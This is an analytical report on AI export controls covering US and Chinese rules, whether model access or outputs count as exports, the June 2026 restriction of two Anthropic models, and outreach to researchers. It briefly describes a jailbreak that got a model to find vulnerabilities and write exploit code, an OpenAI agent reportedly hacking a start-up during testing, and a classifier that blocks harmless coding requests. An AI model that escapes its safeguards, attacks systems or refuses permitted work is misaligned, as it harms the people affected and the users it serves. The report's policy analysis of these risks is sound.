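- even out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the examples;
- train a neural network on them;
- use the trained network to find the object in new imagery.

Because the entry required all four, it didn't cover most general-purpose image software or a trained network on its own. It was also easy to avoid, since many AI engineers work without a graphical interface and could leave it out. BIS used a category of entries that expire after a year unless it renews them, which is meant to give the United States time to propose the same control to its partners. The entry shows the usual difficulty with listing software, which is that a description precise enough for exporters to apply also lets programmers see what to change to avoid the control.

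The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next tried a numerical threshold in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), entry 4E091 of the rule covered the weights of models whose developers keep the weights private (closed-weight models), if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The entry also applied to some weights produced abroad, under a provision in the rule similar to the one for foreign-made chips.

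Companies that keep their weights private seldom send them to customers, so the entry would have mattered most when a company wanted to run its best model in a foreign data centre, or when someone trained a model on rented American chips and took the weights away. BIS warned American cloud companies to watch for the second case, particularly if the customer was the American subsidiary of a foreign firm.

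BIS never enforced the entry, and Morrison Foerster lists it among the parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS removed on 19 November 2026. By then the threshold was out of date. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, some of the Claude models that led the world when they were released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the entry wouldn't have covered them. As the technology improves, a fixed training threshold misses more of the capable models, while a fixed chip threshold covers more ordinary products every year.

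4E091 covered model weights, but the rule didn't settle whether a model itself is "technology", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The question came up again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models.

China has proposed broader controls. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

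Some entries describe a dangerous ability. Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that China would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. Others depend on a model's training data or users. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work.

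The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. The answer depends on how a company offers its model:

| How a company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
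| On the company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Installed locally abroad in other cases | Covered |
| As a new open-source release | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |

The last row differs from American practice. Models that DeepSeek has already published are exempt, but publishing a new restricted model would count as an export. The ministry promises that automatic licences will let companies export almost as soon as they file, so the rule may not delay anyone. It would still give Chinese officials notice before a release, and they could later make the licence harder to get.

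Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The form asks for the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Foreign users had been running DeepSeek's models long before that. The form also suits a licensing deal much better than a public download, which has no single recipient.

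### Why end-use rules miss most AI

Catch-all controls are meant to cover items the lists leave out, but they work best when a seller deals with a particular buyer. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes export rules as built around "discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another". General-purpose AI models often spread in other ways.

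Such a model has no fixed use when its developer releases it. The same image model can sort fruit or guide a drone, and the developer can't say which it will do. The American "high probability" standard doesn't solve this, because it concerns a particular export. Suppose that one in every 100,000 people who download a model works on a missile programme. After a million downloads, the developer can be almost certain that some of them do, but the chance for any one download is 0.001%, which is far from a high probability.

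The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who is downloading it, either. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that Chinese research institutes affiliated with the People's Liberation Army used Meta's publicly available Llama model to build a tool that gathers and processes military intelligence. If the institutes had tried to buy a private copy instead of downloading a public one, Meta could have checked who they were before the sale and might have had to apply for a licence.

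Private transfers have a known recipient, but an engineer can make one by uploading weights to a shared folder, which leaves little for customs to inspect. The law therefore depends heavily on exporters recognising that a rule applies to them, which is one reason for governments to help researchers apply these tests.

Officials may have no grounds for refusal even when they have full information. If a general model is going to the army of a country under no embargo, the answer to all four questions can be no, although everyone involved knows that the buyer is an army. Existing agreements offer some guidance. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 contains criteria for judging whether an arms export might contribute to grave violations of human rights or humanitarian law, and the Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for that law. But states have not turned these duties into licence requirements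 for particular military uses of AI, and they are still debating systems such as Lavender, which Israel has used to select targets. A better-written catch-all wouldn't settle that disagreement, because officials first have to decide which uses it should forbid.

### What these rules can punish and what they cannot prevent

Weinstein and Wolf are more optimistic, because the American rules on what people do with a model apply even if the model is open-source or comes from published research. These rules forbid "US persons" from supporting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missile programmes without a licence. A US person therefore needs a licence to help such a programme use a published model, even though publication exempts the model itself.

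Both key terms are broad. "US persons" include citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. "Support" includes making a shipment easier or performing a service that might help the forbidden use in any way. Weinstein and Wolf also argue that these rules avoid the constitutional problem of prior restraint, or censoring speech before it happens, because they restrict conduct rather than publication.

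The government can also restrict the activities of US persons in areas other than weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022, BIS restricted their help with advanced chip production in China. That December, Congress allowed BIS to control their support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. Weinstein and Wolf suggest that this power could be useful if officials can't write clear technical thresholds for dangerous AI. Officials may struggle to do so, judging by how briefly 4E091 lasted.

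Enforcement also now puts more weight on what exporters ought to know. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* calls the renewed American emphasis on catch-all controls and "high probability" a profound shift, and notes that prosecutors have used the same standard in foreign bribery cases. A company that sells a model to a suspicious customer therefore takes a real legal risk.

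Export rules do apply to AI. They let prosecutors punish an American who knowingly adapts a model for a missile programme, a company that ignores red flags, or an exporter who goes ahead after a warning from BIS. They can also stop a deal if BIS hears about it in time.

These rules can do little about a foreign engineer who downloads a model abroad and needs no American help. Weinstein and Wolf themselves list several activities that the rules don't or couldn't reach, including work by foreigners abroad with foreign-made items outside American jurisdiction, AI development by people who have no reason to suspect a weapons use, and activities entirely inside the United States that involve no foreigners. The first of these has become more important now that the leading open-weight models are Chinese. If a weapons programme can manage with one of those models, American officials have no exporter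 to warn and may have nobody to prosecute.

### When a model generates controlled information

A model can also write something that would need a licence to share if an engineer had written it. American rules define controlled technical information by its content, and the Just Security article argues that a missile design therefore counts whoever or whatever produced it. According to a Lawfare analysis, the definition of "technology" arguably also covers AI outputs that would help with cyberattacks.

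The Law Reform Institute, whose work the Just Security article presents, tested public models from four leading American developers. It asked straightforward questions about several categories of arms, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. An expert who had made export-control classifications for the State Department helped it assess the answers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. The institute has kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules. Because it didn't build anything to check the answers, the tests show that models can write what looks like controlled data, but not that the designs would work.

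If a user in China obtains such a design from an American model, the user is the recipient. Under BIS's rules, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. The article concludes that this is most plausibly the company that developed the model and gives the user access to it. Civil penalties for unauthorised exports don't depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user got the design with a deceptive prompt.

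Other lawyers question whether access to a model is an export at all. The Lawfare analysis points out that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds nothing in the statute or the regulations that makes access to a model an export. But BIS's long-standing view that using online software is not an export applied only if the user received no controlled technology. An answer containing a controlled missile design would not meet that condition, so a company could be free to let a foreigner use its model and still need a licence for one of the replies.

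Much of what a model writes repeats published material, so it is exempt. The exemption is less certain when a model combines scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, or adds information that isn't in its sources. A reply to one user isn't a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

Companies can't realistically check each reply their models give. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the answer also depends on who receives it. The same data might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Users can also lie about their nationality and location. A company could block every subject on the control lists, but its model would then be much less useful for ordinary engineering, and customers could turn to Chinese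 models, whose online use Beijing's draft does not restrict. When the article appeared, neither BIS nor the State Department had given authoritative guidance.

The article leaves aside open-weight models, which make the question harder. If someone downloads a model and runs it on a computer at home, the model's output never crosses a border. The developer exported only the weights, which were public, so there may be no controlled export to license.

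Inside an AI company, the problem is more manageable. Staff often use unreleased models that are more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. If a foreign employee receives controlled information from one, that may count as a deemed export. Universities and defence companies already manage this risk with technology control plans, which combine restricted access, activity logs, staff training and audits. AI companies may need such plans especially for safety testing. Another Lawfare article explains that proprietary information about producing Nipah virus or ricin can be controlled technology. A company that tests whether its model will reveal such information could therefore need a licence before it shows the results to a foreign member of the testing team.

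## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

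### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong restrictions on hacking tasks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to obtain a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic withdrew both models within hours. Its other models stayed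 available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Quartz (2026) put the number at about 100 companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that the second letter didn't mention Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

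### Two accounts of the danger

In the first letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave a fuller explanation. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. He said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

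Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. It also objected to the standard officials seemed to be applying, arguing that every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing a model over one would stop nearly all new releases. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

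Anthropic published more detail at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The first statement had left out that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If those tests are right, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But the tests are the company's own and cover only the examples in that report. Officials may have worried more about the capabilities a better jailbreak would unlock. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic does not mention in either of its posts the request that Sacks says it refused.

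The government has explained less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, a separate Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless CAISI tested the old safeguards only after the letter went out, or officials had evidence that they haven't shared.

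### The two legal provisions

Commerce had often sent is-informed letters, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said using a letter was not new, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, a catch-all rule on military intelligence. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up with military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or certain embargoed countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines the users narrowly, as intelligence or reconnaissance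 organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. It limits the forbidden uses to developing, making, running or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation.

Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in every country. A nurse in Ottawa needed a licence to use Fable 5, and so did a German engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Neither Canada nor Germany appears in the rule, and neither person works for military intelligence. Under the rule, officials must also presume that they will refuse any licence it requires, which, read literally, would have included the nurse's.

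Officials could answer that any foreign account might be a front for an intelligence agency, since the rule covers diversion and covers the named countries' agencies even when they operate elsewhere. But by that reasoning, BIS could restrict almost any online product worldwide as soon as one hostile agency might want it, and the limit to "specific exports" would mean very little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk, but knows of no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

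The second provision was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which concerns emerging technologies. It allows interim controls, and the text on LegalFix lists a notice to a particular person as an example, so Congress did anticipate letters of this kind. But the provision applies only to technology that the government has already identified under an earlier subsection. Identifying it requires an interagency process and, according to the text on FindLaw, a period for public comment.

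On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and whether other developers had received similar letters. Kessler told the House committee in July that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications do. That may be enough for section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how the models came to qualify under section 4817.

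### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions also require an export, re-export or transfer, and it isn't obvious that using a model involves one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item out of the United States is an export, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export". A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing.

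The government could argue that one of three things leaves Anthropic's hands:

| What counts as exported | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign staff who can reach the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular replies | Foreign users who get controlled information | The letter named no replies and no controlled items |
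| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated online access as a service |

The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect almost no one except foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might even shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Lutnick's letter went further and treated access itself as an export. A person who uses Fable 5 sends and receives text but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes calling this a release as a stretch. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one because it doesn't reveal the technology.

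BIS had also told cloud companies for years that their services were mostly outside its rules. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered a company that rented out computing capacity over the internet. The company sent its customers no goods, software or technology, so BIS concluded that the service wasn't subject to the regulations and that the provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. If a customer exported the results of a calculation, the provider wasn't the exporter. In a 2011 opinion, BIS applied the same reasoning to a cloud provider's foreign IT staff, according to a presentation by Burns (2013). In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) also found that no software is exported when customers use it on the seller's server without downloading it.

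Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which may help explain why Anthropic had no way to check nationality in June 2026. But the opinions don't fully settle the question for AI. In the 2009 opinion, the customer ran a program and supplied the data, whereas Anthropic's own model writes the reply. BIS warned in that opinion that different facts could lead to different obligations, and in 2014 it added that "there may be export of technology in this context". In 2009 BIS also reminded providers that the rules against knowingly helping weapons programmes still applied to them.

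The Harvard essay expects the government to rely on distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by sending it enough prompts. The government would argue that if a rival can do this, giving it access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code. It would be odd if the possibility of copying counted for AI models but not for ordinary programs.

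This comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. The objection is simpler for a user in Paris, because the model hasn't gone there in any form and the government still has to identify what left the country. Because distillation also takes a very large number of prompts, it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

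Rozenshtein raises a third theory, under which a reply counts as controlled technology if it would help someone develop or use a controlled tool for cyberattacks. Such a reply would have reached the user, so officials wouldn't need to settle what counts as release. But most replies wouldn't provide such help. To justify blocking all of them, officials would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

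The argument that ordinary access isn't an export looks stronger on the present text. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The House would hardly have needed to pass it if BIS already had power over remote access.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could later describe the worrying abilities in a temporary list entry, like the one it created for geospatial software in 2020. Other developers would then know what concerns the government, and BIS wouldn't have to stretch a rule about military intelligence. BIS would still have to show that access to a model is an export.

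### The lawsuit and later official steps

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind American sanctions. It also argued that the model counts as "informational materials", which the emergency powers act protects from control.

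Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026. The judge may now decide that there is nothing left to vacate, which would leave open the question of whether access is an export until the government issues another letter.

BIS doesn't seem to have issued general guidance on the question either. Its November 2026 rule on data centres restricts shipments of chips, so it doesn't address the question. No similar letter to another AI developer has surfaced, but these letters are private, so this is only weak evidence that none was sent.

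The government has meanwhile come to rely on an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer would also choose "trusted partners" to use the model early. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of such partners first.

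The scheme is less voluntary than it was on 2 June. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models and that companies now know this. A developer who doubts that BIS has this legal power may still prefer to cooperate, because a court case would last far longer than a few weeks' loss of its main product.

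Some members of Congress want the government to have a clearer power to intervene. In July, Ted Lieu, one of the four who had written to Lutnick, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that they did so after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process and technical standards. Without these, outsiders can't rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order.

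### What the order achieved and whom it hurt

Lutnick's letter was fast as an emergency measure. It took two models out of use in an evening, while Wassenaar members can take three years to add an item to their list.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Some of this might have happened anyway, because Anthropic had already spent weeks working with officials on the approach in the executive order, and the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. That testing didn't prevent the crisis, perhaps because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before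 a company withdraws a model.

Anthropic is now drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on added ability. An official with different evidence might score it differently, but both would be using the same criteria.

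The stronger safeguards inconvenience ordinary users because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The system then passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The order also could not be applied to foreigners alone. Asking people to prove their nationality when they signed up would not have been enough, because businesses build models into their own software, and a request may come from an automated tool that serves staff in a dozen countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every such connection and find out which foreign employees could reach the models through it. Few could have done this over a weekend, so the restriction on foreigners also cut off every American user.

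Users in allied countries had no warning. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments there lost access with no contractual remedy. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported damage to allies' cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order made no exception for allied governments. When Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still discussing access for its international partners with Washington.

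Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a leading AI developer should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the US order, which was meant to keep American technology from China's military, could lead American allies to use more Chinese technology.

The letter had an effect only because Anthropic is an American company that keeps its weights on servers it controls. BIS had no comparable way to recall Kimi K3 when Moonshot published the model's weights in late July, less than a month after the dispute ended.

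## What does outreach to researchers achieve?

Outreach means explaining export controls and security risks to the people who develop a technology, ideally before they have anything to transfer. It can help researchers and small companies that would follow the rules if they knew them, and a few cases suggest that it does. There is little evidence about how often it changes behaviour, and it is unlikely to stop someone who intends to break the rules.

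Officials knew which company to write to in the Anthropic case, but they seldom know which university group or start-up is about to send controlled code abroad.

### Exporters who don't know that they are exporters

In EU law, putting controlled software or technology online for people outside the EU counts as exporting it. A doctoral student is unlikely to think of uploading code to a public repository as an export. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) gives the example of a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. Once a researcher posts it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, armed forces and criminals can use it too.

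Researchers may also not realize that their work has a security use. Much university research on AI is theoretical, and doctoral students told Boulanin and colleagues that it takes considerable imagination to see how someone could misuse it. Large universities often have a review board that can advise on misuse and export controls, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves. Many, especially junior researchers, publish without doing so, sometimes even when they are required to consult it. Universities promote researchers for publishing and give them little credit for withholding work.

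Small companies told the same researchers that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Most had no staff to work on them.

### What governments offer

Most governments hold regular export control conferences. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) point out in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* that these can turn into meetings of large, established companies, because smaller ones find them expensive or assume they are not welcome. Nearly all governments also publish general guidance, and many answer individual questions by email or telephone. Guidance for a particular industry is less common, since officials have to keep it up to date.

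The American programme relies more on personal contact. BIS began its Academic Outreach Initiative in June 2022 with twenty research institutions. It chose ones that had ties to foreign universities on the Entity List, hosted a research centre affiliated with the Defense Department, or worked on sensitive technologies. All twenty agreed to take part, according to *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, a 2023 speech by Matthew Axelrod, then the official in charge of export enforcement. An assigned BIS agent meets each institution's staff every three months. BIS also ran webinars, including one on how to research a possible foreign partner from public sources.

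The EU relies more on written advice. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) is non-binding guidance for research organisations, with separate parts for managers, researchers and compliance staff. It includes scenarios from ordinary academic life, which are easier for a researcher to recognise than the legal definition of an export:

| Situation | Does the EU regulation require a licence? |
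|---|---|
| A visitor from outside the EU works with controlled technology on campus | Only when the visitor takes it home or uses it from there |
| A researcher presents controlled technology at an online conference with viewers outside the EU | Yes, for the controlled part |
| A researcher on a work trip outside the EU opens controlled files on the university's server | Generally yes, though some member states ask whether anyone else gets access |
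| A group publishes a paper that contains controlled technology | Yes, because the intention to publish does not make it public |

National rules and sanctions can add requirements. The first and last answers also differ under American law, which treats the visitor's access on campus as a deemed export but exempts much research intended for publication. A group with partners on both continents therefore needs advice on both systems.

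The guidance is weakest on AI itself. The European Commission's guidance includes a table of research areas that export controls are likely to affect, but the row for AI and machine learning lists only hardware, namely neural network chips, neural computers and electronic components. A group that trains models could conclude from this that the rules don't concern it, even if its model is for drones, which the table lists under aviation.

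### A compliance programme for a university AI group

An internal compliance programme turns such advice into a routine. The European Commission recommends seven elements: a public commitment from senior management, clear responsibilities, training, screening, audits, record-keeping, and physical and information security. At least one person should be responsible for export controls, though this can be a part-time job in a small institution. That person should report directly to senior management and, if possible, should not also have to bring in research funding.

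Suppose that a European robotics group wants to train a model to coordinate a swarm of drones. A company will pay for the work, and a university outside the EU will help to test the model. Under a programme of this kind, the project might go as follows:

1. The project leader describes the project to the export control officer before anyone signs a contract. They look for red flags, such as a funder who refuses a clause against military use, or a partner with military ties who gives a civilian purpose. A red flag is a reason to investigate further and does not automatically mean that the project needs a licence.
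2. They compare the drones, code, training data and planned model with the control list. The project leader knows the technology and the officer knows the law, so neither should do this alone. Code written specially for a drone on the list may need a licence, while a general learning algorithm probably won't.
3. The officer checks the funder and the partner against sanctions lists. An American university would also use the free search tool in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Compliance Resources for Academic Institutions*, which covers several government lists at once. The partner may have to sign a statement of what it will do with the model. If the group suspects a forbidden use, it stops and informs the national authority, even if nothing in the project is on a list.
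4. The contract sets out which partner will apply for any licence and who will keep the records.
5. During the project, the group keeps the model weights on a server that logs access and admits only people who need them. It repeats the earlier checks if the partners, the purpose or the drone changes.
6. Before sending the weights abroad, the officer confirms that the licence is still valid and covers this recipient and this version of the model. The group does the same before it posts any code online.
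7. The officer records what the group sent, to whom, when and under which licence. If the group decided that it didn't need a licence, the officer records the reasons, so that an auditor can check them later.

The university can build many of these checks into forms that people already fill in. For example, its foreign travel approval form can include a question about whether the researcher will carry or open controlled files. Administrative staff who handle contracts and purchases can also notice things the researchers missed.

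Such a programme works best for formal projects. A researcher who explains a method to a colleague over lunch, or shares weights from a personal account, goes through none of these checks. AI groups also produce new versions of a model quickly, and a few days of further training on military images could change the answer in step 2. The university therefore depends on researchers knowing when to go back to the officer, which is why the European Commission recommends training them every year.

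### What is known about the effects

The most extensive evidence on awareness of risks in the AI field comes from an EU-funded project by SIPRI and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Between 2022 and 2025, Boulanin and colleagues held seven discussions with people from different sectors, two public panels, six private meetings with companies, five workshops for graduate students and four meetings with professors. More than 200 experts contributed. The researchers concluded that students and small companies had a "superficial and uneven" understanding of how AI could endanger peace and security, and often lacked the vocabulary to discuss it.

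They call this evidence anecdotal. They did not draw a random sample, and people who attend such events are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so awareness elsewhere could be lower still. They also asked about security risks in general, which is broader than export control law. Their evidence gives a good account of why researchers overlook these risks, but it doesn't show what proportion of them do, or whether the workshops changed participants' later behaviour.

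Héau (2025), in *The EU Research Security Initiative*, also reports that AI researchers have little awareness of security risks, and thinks they probably know even less about export controls. Héau's source on general awareness is an earlier article by Boulanin's team, so this is not independent confirmation.

Some evidence suggests that guidance leads universities to act. According to Héau, the EU recommendation of 2021 prompted a growing number of universities and research institutes to start compliance programmes or speed up existing plans. Institutions in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden appear to have been the most active in organising training and contacts with officials. Héau suggests this may be because their governments either issued guidance early or stepped in after violations or near misses. If the second explanation is right, those incidents may have prompted universities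 to act as much as the guidance did. A new programme also shows only that a university has written procedures, which its researchers may not follow.

The European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2025) collects examples of what governments and universities are doing to protect research. A university that wants to copy a good scheme may find them useful, but they were chosen because they are interesting, so they can't show what most institutions do.

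American universities have reported some of their own mistakes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) reviewed these voluntary disclosures and published the common problems:

- At least nine disclosures in ten years concerned exports to organisations on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024).
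- Two universities misused an exception for temporary exports. In one case, someone had carried infrared cameras abroad by hand.
- Some universities released controlled technology to foreign employees or students without a licence, as the University of Rhode Island's *Website Wednesday September 2024* (2024) notes.
- Some failed to keep export records for the required five years, or had none at all, according to Locke Lord's *BIS Issues Export Guidance to Academia*.

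Most of these look like the result of ignorance or carelessness, which training can reduce. But the disclosures include only violations that a university noticed and chose to report. Nine disclosures in ten years could mean that such exports are rare or that universities seldom notice them. If outreach works, disclosures may well rise at first, as staff learn to recognise past mistakes.

Training researchers in export controls can reveal violations that nobody had noticed. Axelrod described a university that sent animal pathogens to research institutions in Canada, Belgium, France and other countries without the necessary licences. Its staff realised this only during a later training session. This is a single example, chosen by an official who was promoting such training.

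Neither the workshops nor the disclosures provide a comparison of the same people's behavior before and after outreach. A university could make that comparison cheaply by training some departments a year before others, then counting how many projects each group sends for screening and how many unlicensed transfers an audit finds. Questions to the export control officer would be easier to count but harder to interpret, because people ask fewer questions once they know the answers.

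### How biotechnology compares

Biologists have a longer tradition of this kind of training than AI researchers. Universities teach laboratory safety and how to prevent misuse, and many DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. Brockmann and colleagues examined whether this experience extends to newer businesses such as cloud laboratories, where customers design experiments online and robots carry them out. As with companies that rent out AI chips, the customer may be in another country, send and receive only data, and hide the purpose of the work.

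Established chemical and biological companies generally know their obligations well. Start-ups often know much less, and universities still struggle to apply export controls despite their experience with laboratory safety. Years of training have therefore done more for organisations that officials already deal with than for new ones. This is discouraging for AI, where small companies form quickly and a few people with rented computers can do significant work.

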